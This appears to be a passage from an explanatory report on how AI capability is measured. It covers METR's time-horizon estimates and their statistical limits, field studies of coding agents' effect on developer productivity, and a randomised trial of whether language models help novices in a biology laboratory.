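When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The number β sets how fast success falls with each doubling of task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve. To get error bars, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of its tasks and runs.

For example, METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A curve through those two points has a β of about 0.56 and gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of finishing an eight-hour task.

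### Common misreadings

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work by itself. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. A long task must be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many agents could share them. Debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another fault, can count as one long task.

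METR timed people who had never seen the projects before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the code would often be quicker, which raises the success rate an agent needs to break even. Suppose a task that METR rates at 60 minutes takes an experienced team member only 30. If writing the request and checking the result still take 15 minutes, the break-even success rate rises from 25% to 50%, although the task is no harder for the agent.

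A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can still succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

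### Changes in the doubling time

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for task length since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though that comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

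Some of that faster growth came from the change of tasks. The estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The old and new error bars for the doubling time overlap.

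But growth had also sped up on the old tasks. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can easily check answers in both fields, which suits reinforcement learning, where a model is trained by rewarding successful outputs. The faster pace may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check.

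METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, and also warned in the title that progress is becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

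| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original tasks, updated | 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 revision | 2023 onwards | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 revision | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as reported | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

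The November estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days, between the two January estimates. Growth has stayed fast, but these numbers don't show that it sped up again or slowed down during 2026. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay on the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from its pace of tenfold a year, and a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

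### The 16-hour limit

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This is a particular problem for a time horizon, because finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks that it fails. With too few failures, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

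The estimates became less precise as models came closer to completing all the test tasks. In the January revision, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, with a 95% interval from about 2.8 to 12 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR and had forecast slower progress, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because the tasks were nearly saturated.

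On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

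The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also added open-ended work, on which models still lag, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR could not have reliably measured a horizon of a working week (about 40 hours) with the tasks it had in May. But very long tasks are expensive to time. A new set of tasks can also change the trend, as it did in January, so the 3.6 months and the earlier 131 days are not strictly comparable.

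### Horizons at higher reliability

Many users need a success rate well above 50%, and the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter the horizon is at higher rates. Ord's model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then:

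p = 2^(−t / h)

Here h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Solving for t gives t = h × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32h, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a 40-hour working week would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR estimated 25 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model o3 shows a similar gap. Its 50% horizon is 92 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, but its 80% horizon is 20 minutes.

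| Success rate | GPT-5, half-life model | GPT-5, logistic curve through METR's two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

Differences between tasks probably explain much of the gap. The half-life model treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but an agent may fail some short tasks every time and complete some long ones every time. The short tasks it always fails pull down the 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found evidence of such differences across METR's data. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, all of a model's runs on a task would have had the same result about 60% of the time, but they actually did 83% of the time.

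The last row of the table shows why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The two curves differ by a factor of four, and METR has too few tasks to tell which is more accurate. The tasks it would need would be very short, which makes them harder to design and time reliably. Broken tasks would also ruin the estimate. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

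METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Kwa explains, METR reads both horizons from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so results on hard tasks also affect the 80% figure. Better performance on tasks that a model solves only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon. If reliability on short tasks had stalled while performance on long tasks improved, this method might not show it clearly.

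### Few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 essay on LessWrong, argues that people drew large conclusions from very few tasks. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's original tasks were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. There were only six tasks lasting two to four hours, and its failure on all of them pulled the curve down.

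According to the essay, developers can also raise their scores by training on similar tasks, since the task descriptions are public and many of the tasks are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises that developers already care about. Kwa largely accepts this concern, because a graded test tends to overestimate performance on real work unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

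A more basic objection in the essay is that the exponential trend might come from the logistic curve itself. Its author reproduced the trend from each model's overall score, without data on which tasks the model had solved. A METR employee replied that other curves also produce an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores rising at a fairly steady rate. Another reader estimated the 50% point using mainly tasks of similar length, and got wider error bars but much the same trend.

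The replies make it unlikely that the choice of curve created the trend. But a single model's result is still unreliable because of the small numbers involved, so a new model that appears 20% ahead of the last one may not actually be ahead. Opus 4.5's horizon was first estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote that its true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

### Uncertain human times

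The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its average. For example, it excludes an expert who gives up after six hours, even though the task would presumably have taken that person longer. Kwa defends this choice by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

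ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters by carrying it through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

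If METR's estimates of how long tasks take are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is also twice too long, but the time between doublings doesn't change. An error that grows with task length does change it. Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks, but the tasks it estimates at 16 hours really take eight. Progress from one hour to 16 would look like four doublings when it was really three, and a doubling time measured as 3.6 months should have been 4.8.

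If METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, which ErnestScribbler could not test, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. Kwa reports that Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, has a related worry that misjudging the length of the longest tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025. The direction of that second error is unknown, and the obvious way to find out is to time more people on long tasks.

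### Unequal steps

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's equation with a single curve for all models that could rise steeply in some places and level off in others.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a modest improvement to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is the same tenfold increase in time but a much bigger step in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested their two statistical models on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and both predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 scores.

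This affects the history of the trend more than the latest results, because the flexible and straight-line fits are nearly the same for the strongest models. GPT-4 and other models of its generation had horizons inside the flat stretch, where a small difference in ability produces a large difference in minutes. That may partly explain why GPT-4's estimates fell so far when METR revised its tasks. It also means some of the rapid growth since 2023 took a smaller gain in ability than the chart suggests.

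METR's chart may still be a good record of ability. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on the tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. So the shape of METR's trend may be a better guide to progress than the minutes assigned to each model.

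The relationship between task length and difficulty need not stay a straight line for tasks longer than the current ones, which go up to about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could jump from one day to one week with little change in what models can do. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. Someone watching for horizons to cross a threshold could mistake the jump for a breakthrough and the stall for a plateau in capability.

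Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. The choice of scale greatly affects how large the gains in METR's data look. According to a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks overall, GPT-5 scored 70% and Opus 4.5 scored 75%. On the time scale, Opus 4.5 scored about double GPT-5 and triple o3. Neither scale is wrong, but a user who wants to know whether Opus 4.5 is worth paying for needs the success rate on their own tasks.

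How long a task takes people may not predict AI success on every set of software tasks. SWE-Lancer is a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, and the price of each job should roughly reflect the hours it takes. Kwa notes that price did not correlate with success when OpenAI tested models on these jobs, and he doesn't know why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the tasks and the people used for comparison.

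### From a horizon to the date of a crossing

A horizon curve can give a rough date for when models reach the break-even success rate, if the user's work resembles METR's tasks and the user knows how long checking takes. For the 60-minute task from the break-even rule, with 5 minutes to write the request and 10 minutes to check the result, the break-even rate is 25%. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model reaches that rate when its 50% horizon is about 16 minutes. If checking takes 45 minutes, the break-even rate is 83%, and the model needs a 50% horizon of about 7 hours.

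Those two horizons are 4.8 doublings apart. At 3.6 months per doubling, the person with the slower check crosses 17 months after the other. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, the gap would be almost three years.

Because the horizon grows so fast, the predicted date would move by only about four months at the current pace if all of METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3. The uncertainty around a single model is larger. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling, so a trend through many models is a much better guide than the latest result.

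The calculation also assumes that checking time stays constant as models improve. Kwa doubts this, because a model with twice the horizon might need half as many interventions but fail in more complicated ways, making each intervention more work. In that case, the crossing would come later than the curve implies.

The gap between METR's tasks and real work may be far larger than any of these errors. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons on METR's scale with horizons based on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach a given horizon in the companies' own work about a year and a half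 after reaching it on METR's scale.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam's METR-style figures are reconstructed from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, not measured directly by METR. Some of the tasks employees give to models may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. The direction of the gap is better supported, since OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America.

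The year-and-a-half gap may be wider for longer tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and the same doubts about impossible tasks apply. If the slower growth is real, users can't just add a year and a half to a date read from METR's chart, and a workplace would have to measure its own success rates to know when AI will reach the 80% threshold there.

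## When did coding agents begin to help at work, and did the tests show it?

Several groups have measured how AI affects programmers' real work, and their results changed sharply between 2025 and 2026. In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By spring 2026, developers at one company were proposing twice as many code changes as a year earlier. However, a study of more than 100,000 programmers found that much less of the extra code ends up in released software.

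### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants worked on open-source software, which anyone can read and help to write. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

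The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers also reported their own working times, but it is easier to record how long a task took than to guess how long it would have taken without AI. The result makes claims of time saved hard to trust unless someone has measured the work with and without AI.

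The trial was a hard test for AI because the developers knew their projects well and the projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They caution that AI could still be useful in other settings. It had already helped in a randomised trial in summer 2024, in which 96 Google engineers did an assigned task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimate that AI features cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, though the confidence interval is wide.

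Models were already doing well on many software benchmarks when METR's trial began, so someone going by those scores would have expected a speed-up. Such scores can mislead, partly because code can pass a test and still be unacceptable to the project it was written for. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, asks agents to fix real problems in open-source projects and runs automatic tests on the result. In a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers found that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes by recent agents. At that rate, a score of 70% would mean acceptable work on only about 35% of the problems. However, the agents had no human feedback, whereas a developer working with an agent can ask for corrections.

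### Why the follow-up was hard to measure

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. When METR (2026) published the results in February, it warned that they were unreliable. When they could use AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

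The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Coding agents had spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 16% to 23% of 129,134 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had adopted them. Some developers declined to join METR's experiment because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

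Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to half an hour but doesn't affect the rest. AI saves the developer 22.5% of the total time. But if the developer leaves those three tasks out of the experiment, it will show no saving, no matter how many developers do the same.

Unfinished tasks can add to the bias. If developers abandon the slowest tasks when working without AI, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Task times were also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

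METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this some support. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. The tasks missing from the experiment were mostly ones where developers expected large savings, so they may have had larger gains too. No reanalysis can determine how much larger, because nobody timed developers doing those tasks without AI.

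Benchmarks and field results at least moved in the same direction. METR's 50% time horizon for leading models rose almost fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In the field, the measured effect went from a 19% slowdown for the original group of developers to an 18% speed-up for those who returned.

A survey doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that was so wrong in the first trial. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR doubts that the gain was that large. METR asked about value because gains in speed can exaggerate the benefit. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of ten, but this adds little value if the dashboard matters little to the project.

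### Twice as many code changes at one company

Company records offer another way to study developers who won't give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

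People don't seem to have responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once. Better models or something unrelated to AI could have caused it. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates for the average effect of adoption, 14% and 18%, partly because they attribute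 the early 2026 surge to the time period rather than to AI.

The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, while the estimate for older projects was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects.

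As output grew, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers can only revert faults they have found, and people were checking changes less closely. The number of pull requests across the company had risen 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. In terms of the break-even rule, the company reduced the time spent checking each change, and it may have let more errors through.

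Checking also cost more than running the models. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026, 20 times the July 2025 level. That was about $19 per pull request, which would buy only a small part of an engineer's day.

Thin review also occurs outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a human review, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

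### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied three generations of AI coding tools using data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared people who adopted the tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (recorded sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone until they finish a task brought it to 180%.

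The gains shrink at each step towards finished software:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of a program packaged for people to use. The 30% increase in releases is compatible with the doubling that He and colleagues found at one company, because they counted pull requests, which come earlier in the process. Demirer and colleagues found an even larger increase at that step, of 2.5 times.

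When there is a bottleneck, output can double at one step and barely change at the next. If a team writes 10 changes a week and can review 12, tripling the writing raises the number of finished changes by only 20%. The team can raise this limit by reviewing less carefully or using automatic reviewers, as He and colleagues' company did, but testing, planning and deciding what to release still take human effort.

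Demirer and colleagues model this by combining, at each stage, the output X of the previous stage with human effort H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, the output of a stage is:

Y = [(X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

If X doubles while human effort stays the same, Y rises by 21%, and even unlimited X raises Y by only 26%. Doubling both X and human effort doubles Y. A better coding model would therefore add little to the number of releases unless it also reduced the human work that comes after the coding.

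Demand can also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, though the increase varied and was very small on one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased on any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which can be valuable with only a few users.

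A coding agent can therefore be well past the threshold of usefulness for a programmer writing code while the organisation gains much less. The crossing will appear later in measures of finished work than in measures of coding, and may never appear there if something other than coding limits the work.

### Comparing two models

If developers refuse to work without AI, researchers can still compare a newer model with an older one. METR tried this in a pilot study of uplift, which is how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned (further trained) an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus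 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

This design avoids both of the main selection problems in METR's earlier experiment. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiastic users have less reason to stay away, and nobody can hold back the tasks where AI helps most. It also doesn't rely on people's impressions of how much time they saved.

The pilot cannot measure the benefit of using AI over using none. If people with Opus 4.6 do this task 1.2 times as fast as people with no AI, then people with Fable 5 do it about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead slows people to 0.9 times their normal speed, then people with Fable 5 are only 1.6 times as fast as those with no AI. The pilot's results fit both cases, so they show how fast AI assistance is improving but not when it became useful.

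The 1.8 is also a rough figure for one task. Making a program faster suits AI well, because the running time shows immediately whether a change worked. Assigning models by person rather than by task makes the result more sensitive to differences in skill between the groups. Only active human time was counted, so a model that did more of its work unattended could look faster even if the whole job took just as long.

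### Scientific software

Coding agents can become useful in science before AI is good at experiments, because many researchers depend on software that small academic teams wrote and had little time to maintain. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (July 2026) describes eight projects, mostly in the life sciences, in which researchers used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite such software. Five projects used only OpenAI's own agent, Codex, and the other three also used Anthropic's Claude Code.

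*From Implementation to Verification* (2026), an article on the report, gives some of the results. One project made quality checks on RNA-sequencing data run 60 times faster. Another cut the time to generate synthetic genomes from 1,610 seconds to 27. A third rewrote a 20,000-line program that matches DNA fragments to a genome, and the new version gave the same results as the old one 99.8% of the time. The first two results measure how fast the finished programs run, so they show that agents helped produce something valuable, but not how much time the researchers saved in building it.

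Agents handled well-defined requests effectively but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid, and they often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. The most successful projects checked the agents' output against an existing program or simulated data with known answers. First versions often came quickly, but unusual cases and small numerical differences took much longer to resolve.

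When an agent rewrites an existing program, comparing the two programs' outputs is an easy automatic check, so the agent can be useful at a lower success rate. Agents should therefore become useful for replacing old scientific software earlier than for writing a new kind of analysis, which has no existing output to compare against. Even with 99.8% agreement, one result in 500 differs, and an expert may have to work out which version is right.

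The report is weak evidence about how often agents help. OpenAI sells Codex, and Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, who wrote the full report, include OpenAI staff and developers of the projects. They chose the cases after the work was done and had no comparison group. The eight successes show that agents can do useful work on scientific software, but the same eight could have been chosen whether most such projects succeed or most fail.

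### Dating the crossing

No single date fits all this evidence. AI sped up a set task at Google in 2024, but in 2025 it slowed the developers in METR's study on mature projects. At the company in He and colleagues' study, a gain on older projects was still uncertain in April 2026. The closest to a common turning point is late 2025 to early 2026, when many programmers, including Karpathy, changed their minds about agents. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-written at He and colleagues' company also rose most steeply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

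It is less clear whether a single new model caused the change. Demirer et al. found that the gains from AI followed the timing of major model launches. He et al. found no extra gain for AI users over non-users after any of three launches, but this was a weak test because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last launch.

High scores on benchmarks of self-contained tasks came before measurable gains for experienced developers, and benchmark results have stayed ahead of the field evidence since. In April 2026, METR reported early results in which agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, while the models that Epoch AI tested on its staff's work in November still fell short of its standard for employees. The two large field studies of output came out in May and July 2026, about half a year after programmers began to describe the change.

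Combining a benchmark with a field trial might have given an earlier warning. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its 59-minute horizon, would have about a 36% chance of completing a two-hour task. By the break-even rule, using it would save time only if prompting and checking took less than 43 minutes. The 19% slowdown in METR's trial implies that they took about 66 minutes. If they continued to take that long, a model would need a 55% success rate to break even, which corresponds to a horizon of just over two and a half hours. GPT-5 was slightly short of this in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 was well past it in November.

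This calculation is crude, because developers often used AI for only part of a task and may have got faster at checking. The trial's confidence interval alone allows a required horizon of anywhere from about one hour to nearly eight. Leading models went from the bottom of that range to the top between spring 2025 and February 2026, so the trial would still have pointed to a crossing within about a year.

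## Does AI help novices at the laboratory bench?

In biology, as in software, models did well on tests before anyone had shown that they helped with the work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That summer, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether models help beginners do experiments. Participants with access to models were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than those without, although they tended to get further.

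### The Active Site trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Over eight weeks from late June 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block risky biology questions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

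The researchers wanted to know whether AI models could give beginners skills that are open to misuse, so the tasks used harmless substitutes to mimic the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the staff taught them only safety. They had to find a method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

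Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models completed all three, compared with five people without them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the other tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
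| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Their success rate was also higher, but if models made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time. The researchers tested four tasks separately, and the chance of at least one such gap among four independent tests is about 22%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% with models against 62.5% without) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because excluding people who dropped out can introduce differences between the groups that random assignment had prevented.

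### Too few finishers to detect a modest effect

Only nine people finished the core sequence, five of them in the internet-only group. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead. The group with models would have needed 13 finishers to pass the trial's significance test, or about 2.6 times the internet-only rate, so the trial could easily have missed a real doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

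The trial found no significant difference, which means only that chance could explain the difference it observed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or raising it to 2.6 times as high.

Based on pilot work, the researchers had assumed that 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of people without would complete the core sequence, but far fewer did. Their largest error was in DNA assembly, where they assumed that 85.5% of people with models would succeed and only 16% did. Forecasters and experts also overestimated completion. In a survey of 77 of them, the median prediction for the group with models was 27%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

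Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, which assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so that results for one task help estimate the effect on another. For a typical task, they estimate that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% chance of some benefit. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned test. The trial is still fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it provides little evidence about a modest one.

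### What the intermediate steps showed

Hong and colleagues also split the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with models was ahead at every step except the final step of DNA assembly.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the 22 steps are not independent. The same people appear in all of them, and anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. A better summary is the estimated probability that models helped people get further, which ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. The researchers also registered one intermediate milestone per task before the trial began. The group with models was ahead on all of these except the one for virus production, where it was slightly behind.

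Steps can give early warning of a crossing because finishing a long job requires success at every one of them. Suppose a job has ten steps and a beginner has the same chance of passing each:

| Chance of passing each step | Share of people who finish |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Equal improvements in people's success at each step of a job raise the completion rate only a little at first and much more later. Someone who measures only completion may therefore see almost no improvement until shortly before most people can complete the job.

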